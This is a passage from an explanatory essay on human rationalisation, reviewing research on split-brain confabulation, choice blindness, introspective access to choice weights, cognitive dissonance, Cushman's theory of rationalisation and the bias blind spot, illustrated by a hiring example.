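But each correlation in the table is based on only five details and uses averages across readers. Suppose the spilled coffee made one reader like the applicant more and another like her less, and both said so correctly. Their reports would average out to no effect, which an outsider might easily have guessed. Comparing averages can therefore hide what people know about themselves that an outsider doesn't. But this doesn't explain why the average reports about liking were so inaccurate.

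### Explanations from half a brain

Researchers can be most confident that an explanation is invented when the person had no access to the real cause. Some of the clearest cases come from people whose surgeons had treated their severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick band of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Michael Gazzaniga began studying such patients with Roger Sperry in the 1960s. If a patient looks straight ahead, anything shown briefly on the left reaches only the right half of the brain, and anything shown briefly on the right reaches only the left half, which controls speech in most people.

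In the 1970s, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a teenage patient a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, and asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand, which the left half of the brain controls, pointed to a chicken, and his left hand pointed to a shovel. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The shovel went with the snow, but no information about the snow had reached the half of his brain that produced the answer.

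The researchers also flashed the word "walk" to the right half of a patient's brain. One patient got up to leave, and when they asked where he was going, he said to get a Coke. Gazzaniga concluded that the left half of the brain contains what he called an interpreter, a process that continually uses whatever information it has to explain what a person does and feels. He thought everyone has one, and the operation merely makes its mistakes easy to see.

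The patients show that a person can give a false explanation fluently and without any sense of guessing. They are weaker evidence of how often other people do this. There were few of them, most had had epilepsy for years before the operation, and only a handful could understand words with the right half of the brain. More importantly, the surgeons had cut the connection that could have carried information about the real cause to the parts of the brain that produce speech. In most people that connection is intact, so a man who picks a shovel because he has seen snow can usually say so. Stafford (2020), in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, considers such cases highly suggestive of what people can do, but not evidence that ordinary thinking is full of invented reasons.

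### Reasons for choices that people did not make

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published an experiment that studied invented reasons in people with undamaged brains. A researcher held up photographs of two women's faces, and participants pointed to the one they found more attractive. The researcher then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain the choice. Each of the 120 participants did this with 15 pairs. For three of the pairs, the researcher used a conjuror's trick with hidden duplicate cards to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

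Participants noticed only about 13% of the swaps at the time. Including swaps that people said afterwards they had suspected, the figure was no more than 26%. Swaps between less similar faces were no easier to notice. Johansson and colleagues called this failure to notice "choice blindness". They don't think people were just being polite, because most of those who had noticed nothing said afterwards that they would certainly notice such a trick.

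Some participants gave reasons that cannot have produced their choice. One man said that he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. Others seemed to be remembering the original face. One man said he had chosen a woman for her smile while looking at a photograph of a solemn one. The researchers found that explanations of swapped and unswapped choices differed little in how detailed, emotional or certain they were.

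They took this similarity as a sign that people may also invent reasons for their real choices. But the similarity shows only that true and invented explanations can sound alike. The trick also removes evidence that people normally have about what they chose, since the face in front of them is usually the one they picked.

In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) asked supermarket shoppers to taste two jams or smell two teas and choose one. The researchers then secretly switched the contents of the jars, and shoppers sampled what they thought was their choice again and explained why they had chosen it. They detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit.

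People can be mistaken about their own moral views, as well as about their taste in jam. In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked 160 people to rate how far they agreed with a series of moral statements. When people turned the page, a hidden patch of glue lifted off some of the statements and exposed others underneath that had the opposite meaning. Someone who had agreed that a government should be allowed to monitor its citizens' internet use might now appear to have agreed that it should be forbidden. The researchers then asked people to read out and explain their answers, including two of the altered ones. 69% failed to notice at least one of the two changes, and many argued for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

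The same group repeated this with 162 voters before the 2010 Swedish election, on issues that divided the two main coalitions. They secretly changed people's answers to favour the opposing coalition. People noticed no more than 22% of the changed answers, and 92% accepted the resulting summary of their political position as their own.

These experiments show that people readily defend a position they think is theirs, much as participants in Evans and Wason's card experiments justified solutions the researchers had given them. They show less about why people held their original views. A participant who forgets which box she ticked may still have ticked it for a good reason. She may also see some merit in both sides of a question about surveillance, and so be able to defend the opposite answer without inventing reasons.

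### Which questions people can answer

The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon thought that Nisbett and Wilson had mostly asked the wrong questions. Ericsson and Simon (1980) proposed in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people can report whatever they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory. People do this best by thinking aloud during a task, but they can also do it fairly well just afterwards if the researcher asks what went through their minds on that occasion.

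People report their own thinking less accurately if researchers wait, ask for a general summary, or ask how they would have reacted in other circumstances. In one study that Nisbett and Wilson cite, researchers asked people why they had accepted stronger electric shocks than average. The researchers mainly compared them with people who had received different instructions about a pill. Ericsson and Simon point out that people cannot remember comparing themselves with a group they were never in.

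They also re-examined evidence that people follow rules they cannot state. In an experiment by William Verplanck and Stuart Oskamp, people put cards in the correct one of two piles on 71.8% of trials but stated a correct rule on only 48.4%. Guessing could explain this gap, because someone who has no idea which pile is correct will still be right half the time. If people know the answer on a share k of trials and guess on the rest, the share they get right is k + (1 − k)/2. For this to equal 0.718, k must be 0.436, which is slightly less than the share of trials on which they stated a correct rule. When Dulany and O'Connell repeated the experiment in 1963, people broke their stated rule on only 11 of 34,408 trials.

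Ericsson and Simon found a similar pattern in Maier's experiment with the cords. Everyone who described more than one step towards the solution also mentioned Maier's hint. Those who did not mention it said the idea had come to them all at once. Ericsson and Simon suggest that the hint had passed through these people's minds too briefly for them to report it.

Ericsson and Simon's argument is a good defence of what people say about deliberate reasoning, but it is weaker for quick judgements, because they accept that people can't report the steps by which they recognise something or use a well-practised skill. People who answer the bat-and-ball problem with "10 cents" can often report that they subtracted a dollar, since they had both numbers in mind. But a student who finds a teacher's accent irritating may never have had the cause of her irritation in mind.

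### Does failing to mention a cause mean being unaware of it?

In a 2014 review, Ben Newell and David Shanks argued that many claims about unconscious influences depend on weak tests of awareness. They wanted researchers to use reliable tests that can detect even faint awareness, to give them as soon as possible after the decision, and to ask about whatever actually affected the choice. In their view, the stocking study fails the last requirement. If people look along the row from left to right and favour the last pair they see, position affects their choice only through the order in which they look, so a shopper who denies that position mattered may be right about what went through her mind.

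Later research supports their doubt that position itself matters. Nakajima and colleagues report an earlier experiment in which researchers put a blood-pressure cuff on one of each participant's arms so that they would pick items off a shelf with the other hand. Those who used the right hand took 62% of their items from the far right, and those who used the left hand took 63% from the far left. Other studies have found that people prefer the middle. *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation* (Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues, 2006) found a preference for the rightmost item in only one arrangement, and people could predict it if they had enough information to imagine the situation. The shoppers' denials therefore don't show that nobody can understand such an effect.

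Some tests of awareness are much weaker than a direct question. Bargh's team inferred that students who supposedly walked more slowly after reading words about old age were unaware of the influence. But in *The perspectival shift*, Stafford (2014) points out that the evidence came largely from a separate group of 19 people, only about half of whom had seen the words. The people in this group could not predict how the words would affect anyone, which is not the same as being unaware of an effect on themselves.

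Tom Stafford, a psychologist at the University of Sheffield, also argues that psychologists too readily draw conclusions about individuals from differences between groups. In the stocking study, for example, about 26 of the 52 shoppers would have chosen one of the two pairs on the right if position had made no difference. About 37 did, so position could have changed the choices of as few as about 11 people. Nearly all 52 denied that position had affected them, and most of them could have been right.

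In *Problems with Bargh's definition of unconscious*, Stafford (2014) asks readers to imagine rating how likeable someone is. The rating depends on the conversation, the rater's mood and how much the two people have in common. It may also depend slightly on whether the rater is holding a hot drink or a cold one. Each participant holds just one drink, so only the experimenter sees the drink vary. Expecting participants to report its effect is like expecting people to report the effect of having been born in 1988 rather than 1938.

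People who are aware of a minor cause may still leave it out because they think it too small to mention or don't know that anyone is interested. Stafford also suggests that giving some reason may be a sensible response when a psychologist asks the impossible question of which of four identical pairs of stockings is best. But these points do not explain the answers of the students who watched the cold teacher. The researchers asked them directly about a large effect, and their answers reversed cause and effect.

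*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article on the stocking study in the journal *Philosophy*, makes a more basic objection. It argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a mental process with the process itself. A shopper who looks inward can observe herself comparing the stockings and deciding, but the stockings' position is a cause of this process, not part of it. The article also argues that sceptics confuse introspection with reasoning about one's mind and with remembering what happened in it.

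The distinction helps explain how a shopper can describe her deliberation accurately and still be wrong about its causes. It gives less support to her answer when she is asked, "Why did you choose that pair?" If she says she chose it for the knit, she is making a claim about what caused her choice, and she can't settle whether that claim is right by introspection as the article defines it.

### Comparing people's accounts with their choices

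A fair test would measure what influenced each person's choices and then compare this with what that person says. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, did this in five studies with 1,144 Americans. In two of them, people made 100 choices between pairs of imaginary homes to rent. A table gave nine facts about each home, such as its size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third study, people chose between real films in the same way, and had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. The researchers told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not tell them that they would have to describe it.

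Afterwards, people rated how much they had cared about each feature. The researchers then used a computer model to estimate this from the choices themselves. In the standard version of the model, each feature has a weight, and a person chooses the home with the higher total:

value = (weight₁ × score₁) + (weight₂ × score₂) + … + (weight₉ × score₉)

Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20, and ignores everything else. Home A scores 0.5 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, and home B scores 0.3 and 0.9. Home A is worth 0.375 + 0.04 = 0.415, and home B is worth 0.225 + 0.18 = 0.405, so she narrowly prefers A. One such choice reveals little, but the model can estimate her weights from 100 choices between homes with different scores.

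Not everyone adds up features like this. People may decide on a single feature, give equal weight to every feature they care about, or note only which home is better on each feature, not by how much. In the example, someone who gave size and kitchen equal weight would choose home B, because its scores add up to 1.2 and home A's to 0.7. These shortcuts can be combined, and the researchers distinguished six methods in all. Many older studies had assumed everyone used the standard method, but only 40% of people did, so those studies may have marked accurate reports as wrong.

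In the remaining two studies, observers saw all of one original participant's choices and tried to work out that person's weights and method. The observers received a bonus for accuracy, but the original participants did not. The table gives the average correlation between the weights people reported and those the model estimated.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
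|---|---|---|---|
| People reporting on themselves | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without those who used only one feature | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Observers reporting on someone else | 0.63 | not tested | 0.32 |
| Share who identified their own method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

People knew well how much weight they gave each feature, though partly because the task was simple. About half of those choosing homes used only one feature, so if they could name it, their reported weights correlated perfectly with their actual ones. But excluding these people changed the average correlations only a little. Among the three features that mattered most to each person, the correlation was still 0.71 and 0.80 for homes and 0.42 for films, so people were not merely identifying the features they had ignored.

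They were less accurate about their method. Between a third and a half identified all of it correctly, while guessing would give 17%. People who had used a particular shortcut were about twice as likely to report it as people who had not.

The comparison with observers contradicts Nisbett and Wilson's prediction that people will explain their own choices no better than outsiders can. It was a harder test than the one Nisbett and Bellows used, because these observers saw every choice and not just a general description. The observers did fairly well, so people could be basing some of what they say about themselves on watching their own behaviour. But people's own reports about their weights explained more of the variation than observers' reports did, twice as much for homes and five times as much for films. By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, these people were aware of what had influenced them.

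Morris and colleagues also asked 147 researchers who study decisions to predict the results for homes. On average, they expected a correlation of 0.44 between reported and estimated weights. Only three predicted a figure as high as 0.80, and senior academics, who expected 0.32, were the least accurate. The researchers' predictions about method were almost exactly right. Specialists had apparently underestimated how well people know their own preferences.

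The advantage over observers need not come from introspection. A person may already know that she hates small homes and work out her weights from that. Morris and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate about their own choices, and observers of a similar age and background did no better than other observers. But a shared background is a poor substitute for knowing someone's tastes, so this evidence does not rule the explanation out. Morris and colleagues suggest changing how people choose in ways nobody would expect, such as with subtle visual cues, and testing whether people can report the change.

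Accuracy varied greatly between people, from almost perfect to worse than guessing. Some of this variation may be measurement error, since each person's correlation was based on only nine features. None of the measured abilities or traits reliably predicted accuracy, including how much insight people thought they had into themselves.

### Which causes people can report

Morris and colleagues made the possible reasons unusually easy to see. People saw all nine features in words and numbers and had to wait seven seconds before each choice, so they could consider every feature in the model. In the stocking study, by contrast, the researchers measured the effect of something that nobody had reason to consider. The two results are compatible if people can usually report how much they cared about the things they deliberately compared, but not what else affected the comparison.

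The same distinction fits most of the other experiments. People know which rule they are using to sort cards, and which of a home's features they care about. They tend to miss causes that change how something seems to them, as when dislike of a teacher makes his accent irritating. They also tend to miss causes they could discover only by comparing themselves with other people, such as the words they happened to memorise. When people do not notice a cause, they may give a reason based on common beliefs about what influences people, and that reason will be right if the real cause happens to be an obvious one.

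People can therefore be more accurate about what mattered to them than Nisbett and Wilson thought, and still be wrong about why they made a particular judgement. The evidence is most limited for decisions like Anna's. She met two candidates, had no table of features to compare, and would rather not think that she chose on charm. Morris and colleagues warn that people may not want to know, or to admit, what influences their choices about other people.

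If Anna had chosen between 100 pairs of candidates on paper, she could probably say quite accurately how much audit experience affected her choices. Her explanation of why she preferred Tom after meeting him is less reliable.

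## What is rationalisation for, and is it always a mistake?

Anna's claim that she chose Tom for his audit experience would do little harm if she made it once and forgot it. But she may come to believe it, and then look for audit experience the next time she hires someone. Psychologists disagree about why people adopt reasons they have made up. They may do it to relieve discomfort, to make sense of their own behaviour, to protect their reputations, or to learn something from what they did.

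### Relieving discomfort

Leon Festinger, an American social psychologist, set out the theory of cognitive dissonance in 1957. Dissonance is the discomfort people feel when they hold two thoughts that conflict, such as "I said the film was good" and "I was bored by it". The discomfort pushes people to remove the conflict. They can't undo what they have done, so they change what they believe or want.

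Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, proposed that the amount of dissonance depends on a ratio:

D / (D + C)

In the ratio D/(D + C), D stands for all the thoughts that conflict with what a person did, and C for all those that support it. Suppose a student tells someone that a boring task was fun, and his boredom counts for 4. If he did it for a small payment that counts for 1, the ratio is 4/5, or 0.8. For a large payment that counts for 12, it is 4/16, or 0.25. The smaller payment gives the higher ratio, so the theory predicts that people who receive less money for saying something they don't believe will come to believe it more.

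To test this, the researchers had male students at Stanford spend half an hour putting spools on a tray and taking them off, and another half-hour turning pegs. They then offered some of the men either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant, who was really working for the researchers, that the tasks were enjoyable. Afterwards, an interviewer who did not know which group each man was in asked him to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely enjoyable). The men believed the interview had nothing to do with the experiment.

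On average, men who did not have to praise the tasks rated them −0.45, those who praised them for $20 rated them −0.05, and those who praised them for $1 rated them +1.35. Festinger predicted this pattern, but each group had only 20 men. The researchers had also left out 11 others, seven of them from the $1 group. Two of those seven had admitted to the woman that the experiment was boring. They had presumably not persuaded themselves otherwise, so leaving them out may have raised the group's average.

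People also seem to like things more once they have chosen them. Brehm (1956), in *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives*, asked 225 women to rate eight products on a scale from 1 to 8. Most of them then chose one of two products to keep and rated everything again. When the two had been close in the first ratings, the chosen product rose by 0.26 points on average and the rejected one fell by 0.66, after correcting for how ratings drift when repeated. Women who received a product without choosing it did not like it more afterwards, so ownership alone does not explain the change.

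However, Chen and Risen pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that ratings can change in this way even if nobody's preferences do. Suppose 100 women give both the toaster and the radio 5.5, because first ratings are rough. On reflection, half of them would give the toaster 6 and the radio 5, and the other half would do the reverse. Each woman takes the product she prefers, which reveals a preference that her first ratings missed. If they all rate more carefully the second time, every chosen product will rise by half a point and every rejected one will fall by the same amount.

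In 2010 Tali Sharot and colleagues avoided this problem by faking the choice. People rated holiday destinations and then picked between two nonsense words, which they believed hid the names of two places they had rated equally. The researchers decided at random which place each person had "chosen". A random choice can't reveal a preference, but people still rated a place slightly higher afterwards if they thought they had chosen it. To study whether such changes last, Sharot and colleagues also had 39 students rate 80 destinations. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* reports that the effect of choosing remained three years later.

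### Working out one's own attitudes

Daryl Bem, another American psychologist, argued in 1967 that these results can be explained without discomfort. In his self-perception theory, people often have no direct knowledge of their attitudes and infer them from their behaviour, as a stranger would. A man who praises a task for only a dollar concludes that he must have liked it. If he is paid $20, the money is enough to explain what he said, so he has no reason to infer that he liked the task. Nisbett and Wilson later took a similar view of how people explain their judgements.

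Festinger and Bem predict the same ratings for different reasons. Festinger thinks people feel uncomfortable and actually change their attitude, while Bem thinks they feel no discomfort and change only their opinion of what their attitude is.

Cushman thinks the evidence is against Bem on both points. People say they feel uncomfortable after acting against their views, and they are more likely to choose something if they have chosen it before. The evidence about discomfort is stronger, because people might repeat a choice if they had preferred that option all along, as Chen and Risen's argument suggests, or if they have inferred that they like it.

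Each theory may be right about different situations. In their reply to Cushman's article, Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones write that most researchers in the field apply Bem's theory when people have no firm view to begin with, and Festinger's when people have a strong view that their behaviour contradicts. Someone who has never thought about whether he prefers Greece or Thailand may have little to go on except what he seems to have chosen, whereas someone who has just spent an hour turning pegs knows that it was dull.

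### Persuading other people

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed in 2011 that people evolved the ability to reason mainly to persuade others and to judge their arguments. In this argumentative theory of reasoning, a person who looks only for points in her own favour is doing what a speaker in a debate should do. She relies on her listeners to look for the points against.

Altay and Mercier (2020), in *Rationalizations primarily serve reputation management, not decision making*, argue that people invent reasons mainly to protect their reputations. If so, people should rationalise more when others are watching, and should choose reasons their audience will accept. Altay and Mercier cite experiments in which people felt less dissonance about things they had done in private. In another study, people who had to justify a decision moved towards what their own culture approves of. People in Hong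 Kong became more likely to choose a compromise between two extremes, while Americans became less likely to do so.

The theory also has to explain why people believe these reasons, when stating them might be enough. One suggestion is that people give false reasons more convincingly when they believe them. Altay and Mercier add that listeners give little weight to a reason unless the speaker sticks to it. If Anna says she hires people for their audit experience and then hires someone without any, her colleagues will trust her less. She therefore has a motive to apply her invented criterion, whether or not it helps her find good accountants.

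This account fits public decisions better than private ones. The women in Brehm's experiment had no obvious need to convince anyone that they preferred a toaster. Perhaps people prepare a defence out of habit, in case someone asks for one, but if so, private rationalisation would not count against the theory.

### Learning from one's own behaviour

Cushman argues that rationalising can improve people's beliefs. Much of what people do comes from instincts, habits and social norms rather than from reasoning about what they believe and want. But natural selection, experience and culture have shaped these influences, so they often lead people to do something sensible. By asking what would have made her action sensible, a person can turn the information behind it into a belief or desire she can reason with.

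He gives the example of an infant who crawls to the edge of a drop and pulls back by instinct. At that moment the infant has no belief that heights are dangerous. But having pulled back, it might conclude that they are. Cushman describes this as working backwards from an action to the belief that would explain it, using Bayes' rule:

P(belief given action) ∝ P(action given belief) × P(belief)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Infants don't do this sum, but we can use numbers to explain the inference. Suppose "drops are dangerous" and "drops are harmless" seem equally likely at first. Someone who wants to avoid injury would pull back 90% of the time if she thought drops were dangerous, and 10% of the time if she thought they were harmless. The products are 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, which add up to 0.50, so the probability that drops are dangerous rises from 50% to 0.45/0.50,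 or 90%.

Rationalisation can produce what Cushman calls a useful fiction. For example, an infant pulls back from a drop by instinct, and the child then explains this as the result of a belief that drops are dangerous. The explanation is false, because instinct was the cause. But drops are dangerous, and the child can now use that belief where the instinct doesn't help, for instance to keep a younger brother away from the stairs.

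Cushman's example of a norm comes from Fiji, where a taboo forbids pregnant and nursing women to eat certain seafood, much of which is toxic. He says most women follow the taboo only because it is the norm, but that a woman who rationalised it could conclude that the seafood is dangerous and also keep it from her baby. Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer object that when researchers interviewed the women, most already believed the seafood was risky. That belief might have begun as a rationalisation, but the interviews can't show whether it did.

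### How the same process spreads an error

Anna can make the same kind of inference from her choice of Tom. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that audit experience is essential to the job. She thinks she would have an 80% chance of choosing Tom if it were essential, and a 40% chance if it were not. After choosing him, she becomes 67% sure that it is essential (0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.67).

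Anna reasons as well as the infant does, but from a worse starting point. Infants pull back from edges because infants have died from falls in the past. Anna chose Tom because he was easy to talk to, which has nothing to do with whether accountants need audit experience. If she now applies the criterion to new candidates, her mistake about Tom may lead her to reject a better accountant who has done fewer audits.

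In another reply to Cushman, Warren Tierney and Eric Uhlmann describe evidence that people do this. In one study, people who rationalised their hiring decisions discriminated more by sex, yet considered themselves more objective. In another, participants judged whether it is right to sacrifice some people to save others. The race of the people who would die influenced which moral principle participants endorsed. They then applied that principle to a second case in which the victims were of a different race, so a principle they had adopted because of a bias affected a judgement to which that bias did not apply.

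### Objections to Cushman

Several critics think Cushman leaves out the harm that rationalising can do. Jonathan Ellis and Eric Schwitzgebel imagine a customer, Dana, who notices that a cashier has given her $20 in change instead of $1. She tells herself that he once sold her a damp newspaper, so keeping the money is only fair. She rationalises before she acts, and doing so may be what allows her to keep the money. It also makes her hard to argue with, because if someone disproves her reason, she can find another. Jason D'Cruz adds that false beliefs can hinder a person's own aims. A man who tells himself that he hides his debts to spare his wife anxiety may not see that he is putting his marriage at risk.

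In his reply, Cushman accepts that there are two kinds of rationalisation, one that serves a person's interests by making her look good and another that improves her beliefs. He says they differ in function but may share a mechanism. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test because a single false explanation could belong to either kind.

Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka argue in *Rationalization may improve predictability rather than accuracy* (2020) that rationalising mainly makes people consistent, and so easier for others to predict and cooperate with. In one of their studies, people thought a child left alone was in more danger if the parent had gone to meet a lover than to work, although the child's circumstances were the same. Their belief about the danger had become consistent with their moral disapproval, but less accurate.

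Stanford and colleagues also object that repeated rationalisation would strengthen a belief without any new evidence. Suppose a man instinctively walks his dog along the road instead of the river, and concludes that he is afraid of the river. The next day he has both the instinct and the new fear. His reluctance is now stronger than the fear alone would explain, so he concludes that he must be more afraid than he thought. If he repeats this every day, he will end up terrified of the river.

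Cushman also does not say clearly when the benefits should appear. Tierney and Uhlmann suggest testing whether people who rationalise more are happier, more persuasive or better at their jobs, as they should be if rationalising improves reasoning. Stephen Weinberg and Jonathan Weinberg expect the benefit to depend on feedback. A driver who invents a bad reason for taking a certain route to work will soon find out that the route is slow, but someone who invents a bad reason not to save for retirement may not discover the mistake for 30 years.

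Cushman predicts that people won't draw lessons from an action they recognise as a mistake. For example, someone who jumps away from a rubber snake does not conclude that rubber snakes are dangerous. But Cushman leaves open how people decide which of their actions to trust, and Anna has no reason to think that her choice of Tom was a mistake.

### How much do people's views change?

Stafford argues that psychologists have exaggerated the evidence for rationalisation. He worked out how far people's ratings moved in the best-known experiments, as a share of the rating scale.

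| Experiment | Comparison | Average difference | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brehm | Chosen and rejected products, after a close choice | about 0.9 on an 8-point scale | 11% |
| Festinger and Carlsmith | Men who received $1 and men who received $20 | 1.40 on an 11-point scale | 13% |
| Sharot and colleagues | Destinations before and after a sham choice | 0.07 on a 6-point scale | 1% |

The percentages depend on which ratings are compared. Brehm's figure adds the rise in one product's rating to the fall in the other's, and neither rating changed by more than about 8% of the scale. Festinger and Carlsmith's $1 group differed by 1.80 points, or 16%, from the men who did not have to praise the tasks. But none of these figures fits the idea that people routinely reverse their opinions to suit what they have done.

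They are also averages, so a difference of 1.40 points could mean that every man moved by that amount, or that a quarter of them moved by more than five points and the rest not at all. Even a tiny change can matter when two options are almost equal, since it may decide which one a person picks next time.

Stafford accepts that rationalisation might be stronger in daily life than in a laboratory, but says these experiments don't show that it is. Cushman replies that we should expect such experiments to produce small effects. A person who has supposedly chosen Greece by clicking on a nonsense word has little reason to learn anything from that choice, whereas someone who feels drawn to Greece in a travel agency may have a good reason that she has not yet put into words. This is a plausible explanation of why the evidence is weak, but it does not supply any better evidence.

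The figures are also weak evidence of how often people give false reasons. Dahl and Waltzer point out that Sharot and colleagues did not show that anyone had invented a belief or desire to explain the new ratings. A person can also give an entirely false reason for a choice without liking what she chose any more than before. People gave such false reasons when researchers secretly swapped the photographs they had chosen. Anna, for example, could be quite wrong about why she hired Tom without thinking any better of him for having hired him.

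### What the accounts imply about noticing errors

If Festinger is right, discomfort after a decision can be a sign that people have acted against their own views. But the discomfort doesn't last, because people relieve it by changing those views. Once Anna has persuaded herself that audits matter most, her choice matches her beliefs and nothing feels wrong. She would have a better chance of noticing if she had written down what the job required before she met Tom.

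On Bem's account, people may have no discomfort to notice, but they should reconsider when they learn what else could have caused their behaviour. A man who believes he enjoyed turning pegs might change his mind if he heard that nearly everyone agrees to praise the task when the experimenter asks. Anna might doubt her explanation if she learned that her company's managers usually hire the candidate they find easiest to talk to.

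Mercier and Sperber's theory implies that people will find their mistakes more easily by arguing with someone who disagrees than by thinking alone. This fits the finding that people rejected many of their own bad arguments when they thought the arguments were a stranger's. But arguing would help Anna only if her critics cared whether Tom can do the job. If they only want a reason that looks good in the file, she can satisfy them with a more respectable one.

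On Cushman's account, a false explanation may still contain a true belief, so if Anna found out that she had invented her reason, she still would not know whether to drop it. She would also have to find out whether accountants with more audit experience do better work. She could learn that from how well the people she hired did their jobs, but not from thinking harder about why she chose Tom.

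## Why do people see bias in others but not in themselves?

If one of Anna's colleagues hired a man he had got on well with, she might suspect at once that the man's charm had swayed him. She might even agree that most managers do this, and still be sure that she did not do it with Tom. *The Bias Blind Spot*, a 2002 paper by the Stanford psychologists Pronin, Lin and Ross, named this tendency to rate oneself as less prone to bias than other people.

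### How to measure a blind spot

Researchers describe a bias, ask people how strongly they show it and how strongly the average person shows it, and subtract the first rating from the second. They usually do this for several biases and take the average:

blind spot = average of (rating of others − rating of oneself)

Suppose Anna rates three biases on a scale from 1 to 7. She gives other managers 5, 6 and 4, and herself 3, 4 and 5. The differences are 2, 2 and −1, so her score is their average, 3/3, or 1.

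Anna may really be less biased than most managers, so this score doesn't show that she is wrong. But the managers in a group can't all be less biased than the group's average. Suppose five managers deserve ratings of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Their average is 4, so if they all judged accurately, their scores would be 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, which average zero. If all five score 1 instead, at least some of their ratings must be wrong.

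We can't tell from the group's score who is wrong, or whether people think too well of themselves or too badly of others. People seem to do both. Pronin (2006), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, describes a study in which students overestimated how much they would give to a charity drive, but not how much their peers would give. In another study, payment made no difference to students' own plans to donate blood, but they wrongly expected it to influence other students.

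The argument also works only if people compare themselves with their own group. If a hundred judges all say they are less biased than the average person, they could all be right.

### Which failings people admit to

In their first survey, Pronin and her colleagues gave 24 Stanford students neutral descriptions of eight biases, such as the tendency to take credit for success and blame failure on circumstances. The students rated how strongly people show these biases on a scale from 1 to 9, and gave the average American 6.75 and themselves 5.31. In *Mind Reading 2.0*, an episode of the podcast Hidden Brain, Pronin recalls that people readily recognised the biases, but mainly from watching others.

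Students at a selective university might really be less biased than the average American, so the researchers asked 30 students in the following year's class to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap shrank from 1.44 points to 0.80, and only four of the eight biases showed a statistically significant difference.

This second survey also asked about putting things off, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long a task will take. The students rated themselves slightly worse than their classmates on these (5.68 for themselves and 5.05 for classmates), though the difference could be due to chance. Pronin and colleagues think people admit to these failings because they can't help noticing them. Someone who misses a deadline learns that her estimate was wrong, but she may never learn that she judged a man too kindly because he was handsome.

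A survey of 76 travellers at San Francisco airport fitted this idea. Travellers rated themselves as less prone than other travellers to biases that are hard to notice in oneself, but no less prone to biases that are easy to notice. However, the hard-to-notice biases also tended to reflect worst on a person, so the travellers may have denied them out of vanity. The researchers could not separate the two explanations.

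### Denying a bias just after showing it

In another study, 91 Stanford students compared themselves with other students at the university on six traits, such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves as better than average. The students then read that 70 to 80% of people do this, and said how the most accurate and objective measures available would rate them. Of the 79, only 24% said that such measures would rate them less favourably than they had rated themselves. 63% said their ratings were accurate, and 13% said they had been too modest.

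Only about 46 of the 91 students could be in the better half, so at least 33 of the 79 had overrated themselves. Since only 19 admitted it, at least 14 overrated themselves and then denied it. This assumes that the students all meant the same thing by each trait. A student who never misses a deadline and one who never lets down a friend might both be unusually dependable by their own standards.

The researchers then looked at how people judge bias in themselves and in another particular person. They gave 20 pairs of strangers a bogus test of social intelligence and told one member of each pair, chosen at random, that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 pairs, the high scorer considered the test more valid than the low scorer did. On a scale from 1 to 7, the high scorers in these pairs rated its validity at 4.53 on average and the low scorers at 2.13.

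All the participants then read that people tend to prefer tests on which they do well. In those 15 pairs, people thought their partner's score had influenced the partner's opinion (4.30) more than their own score had influenced their own opinion (3.57). But this difference came mostly from the high scorers, who rated the influence on their partners at 5.00 and on themselves at 3.67. The low scorers saw almost as much influence on themselves (3.40) as on their partners (3.60).

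The high scorers may have been partly right. They rated the test near the middle of the scale, while the low scorers rated it far below the middle. Since nobody rated the test without first getting a score, we can't tell how much the scores changed each group's opinion.

### How common and stable is it?

In *Bias Blind Spot* (2015), Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues developed a standard questionnaire on 14 biases. People rate, from 1 to 7, how prone they and the average American are to each one. A sample of 661 Americans recruited online rated the average American 1.48 points higher than themselves. By a fairly lenient statistical test, 85% rated themselves as less biased than the average American, and only one person did the opposite. In an earlier group, 83 people took the questionnaire again eight days later, and their two scores correlated at 0.80. A person's blind spot therefore seems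 fairly stable, at least over a week.

Scopelliti and colleagues doubt that vanity alone explains this blind spot. They asked 156 people to compare their abilities with other people's on easy tasks, such as using a computer mouse, and hard ones, such as juggling. People with larger blind spots rated themselves higher on the easy tasks but lower on the hard ones than people with smaller blind spots did. Vanity should have raised both ratings. The researchers infer that people with larger blind spots judge themselves by how well they can do something and overlook how well everyone else can do it.

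People with large blind spots also take less advice. In another study, 178 people guessed the weights of 30 household objects from pictures. After each guess they saw someone else's estimate and could revise their own. The researchers measured how much weight people gave to this advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

If a woman guesses 10 pounds, sees an estimate of 20 and changes her guess to 12, she has moved 2 of the 10 pounds towards the advice, which gives it a weight of 0.2. People with small blind spots (one standard deviation below the average) gave advice a weight of about 0.22, and people with large ones (one standard deviation above it) about 0.16. The difference is small, and both groups relied mainly on their own guesses. It also doesn't show that a larger blind spot makes people give advice less weight, since a general confidence in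 one's own judgement could produce both.

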